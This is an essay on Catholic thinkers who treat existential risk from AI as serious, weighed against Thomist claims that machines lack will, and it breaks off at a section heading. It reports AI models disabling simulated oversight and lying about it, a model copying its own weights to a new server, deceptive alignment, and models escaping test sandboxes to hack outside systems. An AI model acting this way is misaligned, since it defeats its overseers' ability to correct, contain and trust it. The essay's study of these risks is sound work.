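# Catholic theologians and ethicists who treat existential risk from AI as a serious concern

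## What is existential risk from AI, and why might Thomist philosophy seem to rule it out?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI systems will bring about human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. An AI-designed plague that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe. So would a worldwide tyranny that automated surveillance made impossible to overthrow, even if nobody died. The worry is about as old as the computer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, traces it to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, who helped found the field. More recently, some Catholic theologians, ethicists and lay advocates have taken it up and asked the Church to act on it.

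Most Catholic theologians and ethicists who take existential risk from AI seriously belong to a tradition that seems to rule it out. Thomism, the philosophy and theology that follow Thomas Aquinas (about 1225 to 1274), treats understanding and choosing as powers of an immaterial soul, and a computer has no such soul. If a machine can neither understand nor want anything, it is hard to see how it could turn against the people who built it.

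### How people might lose control

The argument for taking the risk seriously uses the terms artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds human performance across all or nearly all cognitive tasks. A single system that could keep a firm's accounts, draft its contracts and design its bridges as well as professionals do would plausibly qualify. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human performance across nearly all such tasks. Such a system might be as far ahead of the best physicists and negotiators as chess programs are ahead of grandmasters. Both terms appear in Church documents. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova*, a January 2025 statement on artificial and human intelligence, describes AGI as a hypothetical system able to perform any task within the scope of human intelligence.

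Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems that in turn develop better ones, could make the distance between the two short. For example, a model might devise a faster way to train models and use it to help train a successor, which would then continue this work.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims and respect the limits that people intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a simple failure of alignment. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach the spot rather than collect the coin, and the two had looked identical during training. Trainers can also reward the wrong thing. In another experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were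 correct, without making the systems more accurate.

Finally, loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or stop an AI system whose actions matter greatly. For example, engineers might try to shut down a system that runs a power grid and find that it has copied itself to computers they cannot reach. Official definitions share this core idea but differ in detail. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" and lists self-improvement among the possible causes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers both passive loss of control, in which people hand over more and more decisions, and active loss, in which AI systems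 undermine the measures meant to contain them.

The argument in its active form runs roughly as follows.

1. Developers are trying to build AGI, and recursive self-improvement could carry them on to superintelligence before anyone has prepared for it.
2. Alignment is an unsolved problem, so a system of that kind may well have aims that its makers did not intend.
3. Such a system would get further with its aims if nobody corrected it or switched it off. It might therefore deceive its overseers or resist shutdown.
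4. Companies and governments will connect these systems to infrastructure, money and computing centres, because caution costs them ground against competitors.
5. A system with great abilities, the wrong aims and wide access could then pass beyond correction, and humanity might end up marginal or extinct.

Laboratory work lends some support to the third step. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes models that, when researchers told them to achieve a goal "at all costs", disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and later gave false accounts of what they had done. In one study, a model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights (the numbers that training produces) to a new server. These are only some of the capabilities a system would need to escape control, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also distinguishes component capabilities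 from full loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines capabilities such as "deception" by a system's observable outputs and their effects, without assuming that the system is conscious.

Experts disagree sharply about the conclusion. Some think extinction is plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. These disagreements are about engineering and how institutions behave, whereas a Thomist's doubt starts with the word "aims".

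### Aquinas on intellect and will

Through the senses, a person perceives particular things, such as this cold, grey stone. The intellect, for Aquinas, is the immaterial power by which a person grasps universal natures and truth. It allows a person to know what a stone is, and that knowledge applies to every stone. Aquinas gives two arguments that the intellect is immaterial in *Summa Theologiae*, his textbook of theology.

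One argument that the intellect is immaterial starts from the claim that people can come to know bodies of every kind through the intellect. If the intellect already had the nature of one kind of body, that nature would interfere with its knowledge of the others, just as a sick man's tongue, coated with a bitter fluid, tastes everything as bitter. Every body has some definite nature, so the intellect cannot be a body. Nor can it understand by means of a bodily organ, because the organ's nature would interfere in the same way.

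The other argument starts from our knowledge of universals. Aquinas holds that a thing receives whatever it receives according to its own condition. He also holds that matter makes a form individual: the shape and nature common to all stones become this stone by being in this lump of matter. A material intellect would therefore receive the form of a stone as something individual, and would know only this stone or that one, as the senses do. But people know a stone "absolutely as a stone", so the intellect must be immaterial.

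In *The Intellective Powers*, a later question of the same work, Aquinas explains how universals get into the mind. He follows Aristotle in denying Plato's view that the natures of things exist apart from matter, ready for the mind to grasp. The nature of a stone exists in stones, bound up with a particular size, place and colour, and nobody can understand it in that state. A power that Aquinas calls the active intellect must first abstract the universal form from these particular conditions. A receptive power, which is "like a blank slate" at birth, then takes in what the active intellect has made intelligible. Aquinas thinks people know from experience that they have an active intellect, because they notice themselves abstracting.

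Aquinas still holds that people need their bodies to think. The intellect does the understanding, but it needs images from the senses, as sight needs colours, and the body supplies them. He grants that thinking can tire the body, but he calls this accidental because it happens through the intellect's reliance on the sensory powers to produce those images.

The philosopher Gyula Klima observes in *Aquinas on the Materiality of the Human Soul* that contemporary philosophers who come to Aquinas hoping for a path between materialism and dualism tend to find the support for his view rather weak. The analogy of the sick man's tongue is easy to criticize. Bitterness spoils the taste of sweet things because it is itself a taste, and it does not obviously follow that being made of matter would spoil the knowledge of matter. The argument from universals is harder to dismiss. Any triangle on paper has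 one particular size and shape, so it is unclear how a physical mark could, by itself, mean triangles in general. That question can stay open here, since the Catholic writers who worry about AI mostly accept Aquinas's conclusion.

The will depends on the intellect. In *The Objects of the Will*, from the second part of the same work, Aquinas defines an appetite as an inclination toward something and distinguishes three kinds by what each follows from. Natural appetite follows from the form a thing has and needs no awareness, as when a root grows toward water. Sentient appetite follows from what an animal senses, as when a dog goes for meat. Rational appetite, which is the will, follows from what the intellect apprehends. It always tends toward something the person takes to be good, whether or not it is, which is how people come to want what harms them.

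Whether the intellect or the will comes first matters for the argument about machines. In *The Will*, Aquinas writes that each moves the other in a different way. The intellect moves the will by presenting it with an end, and the will moves the intellect by putting it to work, as when someone decides to learn a trade. To the objection that this circle would go on forever, he replies that the intellect comes first, because every movement of the will requires a prior apprehension, but not every apprehension requires a prior act of will.

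Aquinas also grounds freedom in reason. When an animal perceives a particular thing, its appetite responds in a determinate way. Humans can use reason to compare many goods, so no particular good compels their will. They cannot help wanting happiness, he thinks, but they choose among the means to it, and to that extent they are masters of their own acts.

### From the soul to the computer

Aquinas wrote nothing about computers, but it is a short inference from his principles that they have no intellect or will. A computer is entirely material. Each of its states is a particular arrangement of charges in particular chips, and it acts only through physical parts. On his premises, it can therefore receive forms only as individual things, and no increase in speed or memory would enable it to grasp what a stone is. Without an intellect to present an end as good, it has no will. It cannot even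 want things as a dog does, because that requires sensation, which Aquinas assigns to a living body together with its soul.

The Vatican text *Antiqua et Nova* reaches a similar conclusion. It says that AI has sophisticated abilities to perform tasks "but not the ability to think", and that talk of machines thinking should refer only to calculation. A footnote adds that even an AGI that appeared truly intelligent would remain "functional in nature". Not all of the document's reasons come from Aquinas. It relies heavily on AI's lack of a body, an emotional life and a personal history, whereas the Thomist inference excludes computers because they are only matter. The two lines of reasoning are compatible because, for Aquinas, a human being is a unity of soul and body. The document also concludes that, between a machine and a human being, only the human being is truly a moral agent.

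Put these claims beside the fear of losing control and they appear to collide. The collision can take the form of an argument:

1. Loss of control needs an agent with ends of its own.
2. Only a being with a will has ends of its own.
3. Only a being with an intellect has a will.
4. Machines have no intellect, however capable they become.
5. Therefore machines have no ends of their own, and cannot escape human control.

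The link between will and intellect comes directly from Aquinas, and the denial of intellect to machines is the inference just described. The first two premises, about what it takes to escape control and what it takes to have an end, come from elsewhere and need a separate defense. A Catholic who accepts Aquinas on the soul and still fears loss of control must reject at least one of the first two premises.

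The tension appears within Catholic teaching itself. A single paragraph of *Antiqua et Nova* states both that AI systems ultimately pursue goals humans have assigned to them and that, as the systems become more capable of independent learning, the human ability to maintain control over them "may effectively diminish".

### How much authority a Church document has

The weight a Catholic should give a statement about machine intelligence or existential risk depends partly on who issued it and in what form. The Church's teaching authority, the magisterium, belongs to the pope and the bishops, who exercise it in documents of different rank.

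An encyclical is a papal letter of high teaching authority, addressed to the Church and often to everyone. Catholics owe it serious assent even where it defines no dogma. Pope Leo XIV signed one on AI on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*. The Vatican's press notice of 25 May, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), gives the encyclical's subject as safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence.

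*Antiqua et Nova* is a doctrinal note, a document issued by a dicastery, or department, of the Holy See, the Church's central government. Two dicasteries issued it jointly, one responsible for doctrine and the other for culture and education. Pope Francis approved it on 14 January 2025 and ordered its publication, so it carries authority, though less than a letter in the pope's own name. Catholic Outlook's *Magnifica Humanitas*, a guide to Leo's encyclical, treats the note as the groundwork on which he built.

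The International Theological Commission, a body of theologians who advise the dicastery for doctrine, ranks lower still. Its studies are not in themselves acts of the magisterium, but they can gain influence when a higher document draws on them. *Antiqua et Nova*, for example, quotes the commission's *Communion and Stewardship* (2004) on the human vocation to live in communion with others. *Antiqua et Nova* also refers readers to *Encountering Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a book by a research group attached to the dicastery for culture, for further discussion, but this does not make the book's contents Church teaching.

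An adviser's personal opinion has no teaching authority. Priests who advise the pope on AI and philosophers who belong to pontifical academies speak only for themselves when they write books or sign open letters, and other Catholics are free to disagree.

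## Which Catholic writers take the risk seriously, and how far does each go?

Catholics who warn of catastrophe from AI fear different catastrophes. Some think that AI systems could escape human control or help end human life, and they want people to act before that happens. Others oppose superintelligence mainly because it would take decisions away from human beings, which would trouble them even if nobody died. Still others expect people to do the damage by using AI to fight wars or gather power that nobody can challenge.

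Thomism raises a difficulty for only one of these fears, that an AI system will itself escape human control. Anyone who holds this fear has to explain how a system without ends of its own could do so. Nothing in Aquinas counts against the danger of a general launching autonomous weapons, because the general has an intellect and a will. A society can also hand its decisions to machines whether or not the machines have wills. It therefore matters which fear a writer has stated, and several have stated more than one.

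### Extinction and loss of control

Brian Patrick Green, who directs technology ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, warned in June 2026 that recursive self-improvement "could spiral out of control" and produce systems that are "not friendly", according to the center's *Catholic Expert Backs Anthropic's Call to Slow Advanced AI Development*.

Charles Camosy, a moral theologian at the Catholic University of America, has set a short deadline for acting. He was responding to two disclosures in July 2026. OpenAI reported that its models had broken out of a sealed test environment while solving a task and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then examined its own records and found three cases in which a Claude model had entered outside organizations' real systems. Gina Christian reported Camosy's reaction for OSV News, a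 Catholic news agency, in *Security issues show AI needs greater human oversight, say Catholic experts*.

Camosy said that AI companies are caught in a "kind of prisoner's dilemma" in which all of them might be safer if everyone slowed down, but any company that slowed down alone would lose out. He reads Pope Leo's call to "disarm" AI, in the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, as a call to end this race too. He wants the pope to travel to Silicon Valley very soon and bring together AI companies from there and around the world, so that humans remain in control. He thinks nothing less dramatic could change the culture. "We likely have months, not years, to act", he told Christian. He fears loss of control, but in these remarks he did not mention extinction or explain why he thinks in months.

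Matthew Harvey Sanders, a technologist, has described the danger at greater length. His company, Longbeard, makes Magisterium AI, a chatbot that answers questions from a database of Church documents. In a lecture at St Patrick's church in Soho, London, on 5 December 2025, Sanders said he was speaking as neither a theologian nor a philosopher. He said that recursive self-improvement might take AI from human-level intelligence to superintelligence in "months or even days".

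He also said that, according to recent surveys, the average AI engineer sees a roughly 40% chance that the technology will lead to "catastrophic, civilizational destruction". He did not name the surveys, so the figure is hard to check. He said that if a structural engineer gave a bridge a 40% chance of collapsing, people would close it until someone had made it safe, but that Silicon Valley is expanding AI instead.

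Sanders argued that the movement for a pause had failed because the United States and China each believe the other would race ahead, and that nobody can count on governments to stop the race. Instead of a pause, he proposed formation, the Catholic term for educating a person's mind, character and faith together. People who know what a human life is for, he said, could turn down a life of leisure in virtual reality and tell a superintelligence, "You are a tool." He called evangelization "the single most important task of the AI age".

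This addresses only part of the danger he described. Much of the lecture is about people who lose their work to machines and then their sense of purpose, and formation might well help them. It would do much less for people on a bridge that collapses, and telling a superintelligence that it is a tool does not make it behave like one.

Sanders's comments on the July incidents are more useful because they combine the two beliefs that seem to conflict. He objected to news stories about AI "going rogue" because they give the systems "a will they do not have" and, he thought, excuse the people responsible. Both companies had deliberately switched off the safeguards that normally stop a model from carrying out cyberattacks. OpenAI then underestimated what its models could do, and Anthropic failed to look at incidents from April until late July. He told Christian that the systems had done exactly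 what their makers built them to do, only more competently than anyone had planned. He called this "obedience, and it ought to worry us more" than rebellion.

"Exactly" is too strong, because Anthropic judged in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that its models' behaviour was misaligned, since they had discounted evidence that the systems they were attacking were real. One can accept that judgment and still agree with Sanders that the models had no will. He seems to hold the Thomist conclusion, though perhaps not the reasoning behind it. In another lecture, reported in the Religion Media Centre's *The church must have a role in its development of AI*, he said that AI "performs tasks but does not think" and that only human beings are moral agents.

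He has since moved closer to those who want AI development to slow down. In September 2026 several leaders of AI companies called for a slower pace, and almost 1,400 employees of such companies asked the US government to support an international effort to achieve it. Gina Christian (2026) reported in *Experts* that Sanders called the warnings "reasonable" and "overdue". His emphasis was different two months later, when Shiner (2026), in *Catholic AI leader likes new tech's chances to serve evangelization*, asked him about the Church. He named three main problems: the false affection of chatbots, reliance on systems with somebody else's worldview built into them, and forgery. That week he also told Clarke (2026), in *The Catholic tech leader facing the brave new A.I. world*, that moving ahead with AI is "absolutely worth the risk".

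A person can want a technology and still want it to arrive more slowly. It is harder to argue that the technology is worth a 40% chance of losing civilization, so Sanders probably either does not accept the figure he quoted or had smaller risks in mind in November. He also has a commercial interest in the answer, since Longbeard uses models from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

Scott Hurd took up the subject well before the 2026 incidents, in a two-part commentary published in early April 2024 by EarthBeat, the environmental section of the National Catholic Reporter. In the first column he calls himself an "AI doomer", meaning that he sees generative AI as an existential threat. Some people call the threat "total". Hurd writes that as a person of faith he is not sure he can go that far, "but on some days I come close". He does not explain what in his faith holds him back. In the sequel, *Hope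 for an AI doomer*, he describes himself as a "card-carrying" doomer and allows that Pope Francis may not be one.

Hurd writes as a Catholic, and in the opening column he jokes that his only expertise is in imagining the worst. He argues by analogy with climate change, drawing on *Laudato Si'*, Francis's 2015 encyclical on the environment. He thinks AI and climate change both come from what Francis called the "technocratic paradigm", in which people surrender more and more of life to technology and treat it as the key to existence. In both cases, a few people and multinational companies hold most of the power. Technology also now changes faster than societies can adapt, which the encyclical calls "rapidification".

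Hurd then considers how AI might affect work, worship and responsibility for the poor. He expects many people to treat an advanced AI as a god and consult it like an oracle, though he does not believe anyone in Silicon Valley is building an actual one. He is at least as worried about the builders, and notes that several of them have prepared private refuges for an apocalypse while racing to develop the technology that might cause it.

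The analogy gives good support to a worry about concentrated power, but it has little bearing on whether machines could kill everyone. For that, the column relies on people in the industry, citing the conjecture of Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, that powerful AI would treat people the way people treat animals, mostly kindly until the animals get in the way. It also cites a poll in which 42% of chief executives thought AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years. That figure is the share of executives who thought it possible, not the probability that it will happen.

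In the encyclical, Francis says that people can no longer meet doomsday predictions "with irony or disdain". Hurd takes this as papal support for his own doomerism, but Francis was writing about the environment. Elsewhere Hurd quotes Francis as warning of a technocracy that "sees no special value in human beings", but the quotation leaves out words from the middle of the sentence. In the full sentence, the technocracy sees no intrinsic value in lesser beings, and an opposite extreme sees no special value in humans.

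Hurd's proposals are modest compared with the label. He favours stronger international institutions, including a body to regulate AI, and public resistance to the companies' vision of the future. He concludes that he sees "plenty of risk" with AI and wants "to see it managed".

Other writers for Catholic readers have used the July 2026 incidents as a concrete case. Peck (2026), in *AI is slipping beyond human control, and experts are alarmed*, a commentary for the website Global Catholic, cites AI agents that broke out of their training environment and hacked a technology company. Peck argues that they showed how systems pursuing a single goal could wreak havoc on humanity. This is close to the standard argument about alignment, and it attributes the danger to the pursuit of a goal without suggesting malice.

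### The end of human agency

Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar and moral philosopher who advises the Vatican on AI, says in *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence* that AI must never become humanity's master. He also signed the October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*.

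This kind of objection can still apply even if the alignment problem is completely solved. A superintelligence might run hospitals, courts and ministries better than people did and never disobey an instruction. It would put nobody in danger, but citizens would gradually stop governing themselves, and after a generation or two they might no longer know how. A Catholic who believes that God gave human beings responsibility for their own lives and for the earth has a reason to refuse that arrangement, however well the machine performs.

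In practice, the worry about agency overlaps with the worry about control, because handing over decisions until nobody can take them back is a passive loss of control. The October statement covers both concerns. Its prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence "safely and controllably", and until the public strongly supported building it. William Jones, an advocate at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the statement, also raises both catastrophic risk and AI "supplanting human agency" in *How the Pope Can Fight AI Disaster*, published in Compact.

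### War and human weakness

Fr Michael Baggot of the Legionaries of Christ teaches bioethics at Rome's Pontifical Athenaeum Regina Apostolorum and theology at the city's Pontifical University of St Thomas Aquinas. In late 2025 he joined Jones and another advocate, John-Clark Levin, on Catholic Futurist's podcast episode *Can the Pope stop the AI arms race?* to discuss the AI risks that worried each of them most.

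Baggot worried that fear of a rival might drive generally good people to compromise their principles. If Americans expect AI to give another power a decisive military advantage, perhaps through biological weapons, they may rush to build lethal autonomous weapons, which can attack without a human decision. They may tell themselves that they would rather not, but losing to the rival seems worse to them than the risk they are running. Baggot called this "a kind of existential gamble". He thought it naive to expect the major powers to resolve all their conflicts straight away, and proposed that they begin by recognizing that recklessness is in nobody's interest.

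Baggot's example resembles Camosy's prisoner's dilemma, but Camosy fears that humans will lose control of AI, whereas in Baggot's example they keep control throughout and use it badly. A Thomist can accept every step of the example without taking a position on machine minds.

Later in the Catholic Futurist conversation, Baggot discussed companion chatbots. He said developers were rushing out ever more engaging products whose workings they often could not interpret, though he did not accuse them of wanting teenagers to kill themselves or adults to become delusional. Societies that tolerated such harms as collateral damage, he warned, might face "an even greater kind of existential crisis". Even if people avoided destroying themselves with biological or other weapons, he said, they could drift into a parallel world of artificial relationships and forget how to be friends.

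The word "existential" refers to survival in the remark about weapons, but to whether people live good human lives in the remark about companions. Sanders made a similar shift in London when he spoke of an "Existential Cliff" and then discussed paralegals and accountants losing their jobs. Counting the Catholics who call AI an existential threat would therefore overstate how many fear extinction.

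In the podcast, Jones and Levin came closer than Baggot to the usual argument for loss of control. Jones described a world in which people gradually surrender decisions to AI. Levin described deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that its developers will release it. Baggot neither endorsed nor disputed either account.

In his public comments on *Magnifica Humanitas*, he has discussed only other subjects. On 2 June 2026, in an episode of the American radio programme *On Point* titled *Why the pope wants to 'disarm' AI*, he criticized autonomous weapons because they distance people from the brutality of war, obscure who is responsible for a killing, and make war look less burdensome to the country that owns them. He criticized transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings radically through technology, for "settling for too little" because it seeks a longer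 life of the same kind, when Christianity offers a life of grace. He also spoke about the workers who mine minerals for AI hardware or label violent images for a living.

On 30 July Baggot spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations webinar *Pope Leo XIV and Human Dignity in the Age of AI*. He argued that people can sacrifice actual human beings to a vision of humanity's future, and gave the example of using AI to select embryos for height or intelligence. He said nothing about extinction or loss of control. An audience member asked the panel about a proposed agreement between the United States and China to postpone superintelligence until 2040, but time was short and the moderator gave the question to a specialist in nuclear security. Baggot's silence is therefore only weak evidence that he dismisses the danger.

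He does not oppose AI itself. In The Catholic Register's *Catholic Church's guidance can be useful for AI* (2026), he urges more Catholics to become developers, and on the podcast he was enthusiastic about AI in medicine and schools. He also sits on the scholarly advisory board of Magisterium AI, which makes him a colleague of sorts to Sanders, so their agreement that Catholics should help build AI is not that of two independent observers.

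### How large the group is

The group appears to be small. *The race to AGI-pill the pope*, Hart's December 2025 article for The Verge, reported that Levin had assembled a loose network of about three dozen people to bring the risks of AGI to the Vatican's attention. That figure is not a count of theologians, because it includes scientists and policy researchers as well as priests and academics. It also leaves out some people who share the network's aims.

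Baggot, Benanti, Camosy and Green hold academic or ethics posts, while Sanders runs a company and Hurd wrote as a columnist. Of the four scholars, Camosy and Green speak most directly about humans losing control of AI. Baggot and Benanti work in Rome, and Camosy and Green work in the United States. Most Catholics live outside Italy and the United States, and theologians who write in Spanish, Portuguese or Polish may also have taken up the subject, but English-language news would be slow to cover them.

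Much of the evidence for what these people think comes from talks and interviews. Baggot's views come from podcasts, a radio programme and a webinar. He had already discussed superintelligence on another podcast, the Future of Life Institute's *Michael Baggot on Superintelligence and Transhumanism from a Catholic Perspective* (2025). Sanders's views come from lectures and interviews, including an interview in Crux, a Catholic news site that Longbeard has sponsored for years, as Shiner disclosed. Hurd's columns and Benanti's essay are written arguments, but for general readers.

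Interviews are good evidence that someone is worried, but much poorer evidence of how likely that person thinks a catastrophe is, or of the premises behind the worry, because reporters seldom ask and listeners seldom object. A scholar testing Camosy's "months, not years" would have a deadline to examine but no argument for it.

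## What does Brian Patrick Green argue?

Brian Patrick Green, the Santa Clara ethicist who warned that self-improving AI could spiral out of control, has written about human extinction since at least 2016. Camosy and Sanders mostly assume that humanity's survival matters, but Green tries to prove it. He draws on natural law, the moral principles that, in Catholic teaching, people can know by reasoning about human nature, without revelation.

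Before he turned to AI, Green took a degree in genetics, worked in molecular biology and found that laboratory work did not suit him, as he told Camosy in a 2019 interview. He then joined Jesuit Volunteers International, which sent him to teach high school in the Marshall Islands from 2001 to 2003. The United States had tested hydrogen bombs there, and the rising sea now threatens to make many of the islands uninhabitable. In *Risk* (2017), an essay for his university's magazine, Green recalls that the American military base on Kwajalein Atoll built its seawall higher. He concluded that people can endanger their own existence with technologies they meant for good. After a doctorate in Berkeley, he moved to Santa Clara, where he teaches AI ethics and space ethics to graduate engineers, according to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' biography, *Brian Green*.

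In a short statement in his Future of Life Institute profile, *Brian Green*, he also explains why he cares about AI existential safety. He writes that human life, culture and civilization are "worth protecting", and he tries to protect them in four ways. He works directly on AI risk and safety. He trains the people who build AI, and those who teach them, to use practical ethical tools. He works on refuges from existential risks, both on Earth and off it. He also helps cultural institutions such as the Vatican learn about the dangers and opportunities of AI.

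Green acknowledges that commercial pressure can limit what ethics training for engineers achieves. At the Council on Foreign Relations webinar in July 2026, he said that some technology companies promote ethical thinking among their staff while others actively suppress it. A startup has to survive each quarter, and he thought that the rush to release a product "starts to short circuit" ethical thought. He said decisions often come down to the bottom line.

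### The five values

Green set out the natural-law argument in *A Catholic Vision for a Positive Future*, which the Future of Life Institute published in June 2024. He begins with the theological premise that God is existence itself as well as love, so to love God is to will to go on existing. Evil, in his view, rejects existence and therefore destroys itself and bystanders too.

He then names five values: survival, sustainability, sociality, education and truth-seeking. By sustainability he means chiefly that humanity should last, and by sociality that people should live in a functioning society. Green thinks an atheist can prove all five by *reductio ad absurdum*, which establishes a claim by showing that its denial leads to absurdity. He gives the proof in only a few lines. Spelled out, it goes roughly like this:

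1. Reasoning needs living reasoners, and it lasts only if others take their place when they die.
2. People learn to reason from one another, so they need a society and an education.
3. Reasoning aims at truth, and it would be pointless for anyone who did not care about truth.
4. Someone who argues against any of the five values is reasoning, and so depends on all of them.
5. To deny the values is therefore to deny the foundations of reason itself.

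Green finds the same list in Aquinas's treatise on law in the *Summa* (question 94, article 2). Aquinas starts there from the natural inclinations of human beings. Like everything else that exists, they tend to preserve their own being. Like other animals, they have young and raise them. As rational creatures, they want to know the truth, especially about God, and to live in society. The five values correspond fairly well to these inclinations, but that they are "logically demonstrable" is Green's own claim. Aquinas does not try to prove them. He compares the first precepts of natural law to the first principles of logic, which are self-evident and cannot be derived from anything more basic.

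The list includes more than survival, so it is also a reason to oppose a permanent tyranny, under which people would stay alive but lose their free society and, perhaps, the ability to seek the truth. Green therefore wants machines that protect people's lives and also help them live freely and become educated.

### Does the proof work?

A person must be alive to argue, but arguing doesn't commit her to wanting people to go on living. A firefighter can hope for a world without fires without contradicting herself, even though firefighting depends on fires. Similarly, someone might use reason to conclude that reasoners should die out. The conclusion may be dreadful, but she needs to be alive only while she argues for it.

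The philosopher Ian Stoner makes a similar objection with a story in *Against the Supposed Obligation to Prolong the Human Species* (2024). He criticizes a passage in Green's textbook *Space Ethics* about people who think humanity is so destructive that it deserves to go extinct. Green calls their position "an ethical argument for removing ethics from the universe" and therefore incoherent. Stoner imagines an explorer, Bea, who crashes alone on a distant planet. Its inhabitants are gentle and intelligent but have no concept of obligation, so Bea is the only moral agent there. She discovers that her brain waves are killing them and most other life there. She tries every technical remedy, and when they all fail she stops eating and dies.

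Bea has removed ethics from the planet for an ethical reason. Stoner thinks this is no more contradictory than a soldier throwing himself on a grenade to save his friends. A Catholic may well object that Bea has killed herself. But Stoner also describes five hundred stranded explorers who would destroy the planet only if they had children, and their choice to remain childless is also hard to call incoherent.

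I think Stoner is right about this, or at any rate that Green's short proof has no answer to him.

Stoner also argues that humans should let themselves die out for the sake of Earth's other creatures. This is a much more ambitious claim, and one can reject it while granting that it is coherent.

The failure of Green's proof matters little to his argument about AI. Unlike Bea, who dies to save something, humanity would probably save nothing by dying in an AI catastrophe. Few people in the debate over AI want humanity to end, either. Green himself says that those who want to speed up AI and those who want to slow it down both believe their approach does more for human survival, so he can take that shared aim as a premise without proving it. A Catholic who wants a stronger basis for the premise can go back to Aquinas and treat survival as a good that people recognize because of their nature,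 although this will persuade fewer outsiders.

### Must the survivors be human?

In *Ethical Reflections on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), published in the journal *Scientia et Fides*, Green adopts the philosopher Hans Jonas's idea that the one truly categorical imperative is that human beings should exist. Before nuclear weapons, nobody could choose extinction, so ethics could take human existence for granted. Green sums up the new situation as "No human; no ethics." But he recognizes that the reasoners ethics needs may not have to be human. In the preceding sentence, he says that ethics requires humans "or at least some material, free, and rational creatures".

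Given this qualification, if AI systems could be free and rational, a world that contained only such systems would still have ethics in it, and the argument would give no reason to regret the loss of humanity. To avoid this result, Green needs to show that machines cannot reason in the relevant sense, as Thomists believe. That doctrine seems to make an AI takeover impossible, but it also implies that a takeover would be worse if it happened, because the machines that replaced us would understand nothing. Green does not commit himself to the doctrine, however, as his remarks on machine consciousness show.

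Aquinas offers another argument for preserving the human species in particular. When he defends virginity later in the *Summa*, he says the duty to have children falls on the human community as a whole, not on each member. That is a duty to keep humanity going, which no machine could fulfil, and it would also rule out the choice Stoner recommends. But the duty concerns procreation, and Aquinas was not thinking about how much risk a community may run.

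### What is a smaller risk worth?

People who agree that humanity should survive must still decide how much to give up for a slightly better chance of survival, for example by accepting a delayed cancer drug or a slower economy. Green comes closest to an answer in *Emerging Technologies, Catastrophic Risk, and Ethics* (2016), a conference paper for engineers. In the abstract, he contrasts the "great, but finite" benefits of new technologies with extinction, which he calls "an infinite loss".

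Expected-value calculations cannot distinguish between small and large risks of extinction if extinction counts as an infinite loss. If a technology has probability *p* of ending humanity, at a loss of *L*, and otherwise brings a benefit of *B*, its expected value is (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*. When *L* is finite, the technology is worth having if *p* is less than *B*/(*B* + *L*), so the larger the loss, the smaller the risk people should tolerate. When *L* is infinite, the expected value is minus infinity for every *p* above zero. A one-in-two chance of extinction then counts as exactly as bad as a one-in-a-billion chance, and reducing the risk from the first to the second achieves nothing.

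Ranking options first by their risk of extinction, and using benefits only to break ties, could repair this, but it would require people to give up any benefit, including most of medicine, for the smallest reduction in risk. Green's recommendations are far milder. He wants scientists and engineers to keep risky research within their professions, to steer development towards good uses, and to prepare for disaster in case the first two measures fail. The first recommendation is now hard to apply to AI. In June 2026 Anthropic objected to withdrawing a model that it said hundreds of millions of people were using.

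Green has changed how he ranks survival. In 2018 he called it "the paramount goal of ethics", and in the title of a paper published in *Futures* the next year, he called self-preservation humankind's "first ethical priority". By 2024 he listed survival as one of five values and described truth as paramount too. Both values cannot come first when they conflict. In his 2024 essay, Green addresses one such conflict by saying that people should be free to argue against human survival, but that society may restrict actions that threaten it. This position leaves open how far legislators should go in restricting those actions.

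### Refuges

Most proposals about AI risk aim to prevent a catastrophe. A refuge is for survivors if prevention fails, and Green calls it a strategy of adaptation rather than mitigation. In *Risk* he applies the same distinction to climate change, where renewable energy is mitigation and a sea wall is adaptation.

He argues in the 2019 *Futures* paper that, in the words of its title, "rapid space settlement is necessary". According to *A Bright Future for Settler Colonialism?*, a critical history of ideas about colonizing space, Green regards rapid expansion beyond Earth as almost a "moral imperative", because morality would die with the human species. This is the same as his argument about reasoners, except that the threat is an asteroid rather than an AI system. Others doubt that space would make anyone safer. Milligan (2024) contrasts Green's textbook, which surveys the debate, with the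 work of Daniel Deudney, who thinks people should give up many of their ambitions in space.

How much a refuge would help depends on the catastrophe. A sealed settlement, on Earth or Mars, might well outlast an AI-designed plague. It would offer much less protection against a superintelligence trying to reach it. Such a system could presumably send a radio signal or a rocket as easily as people can, and the settlement's air and water would depend on computers. A Martian town that could survive without supplies from Earth is also far in the future, so it offers little to anyone who expects a catastrophe within months.

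Green's less dramatic ideas about adaptation may be more useful. In the 2018 paper, he warns that people let their backup systems decay once a technology seems reliable. If cars had no manual controls and nobody learned to drive, a software failure could stop a country's transport, and hospitals and water supplies might fail with it. Preserving manual controls and the skills to use them would be a kind of refuge. People could also switch off a system that had gone wrong more easily, because they could manage without it.

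### From human misuse to the machine itself

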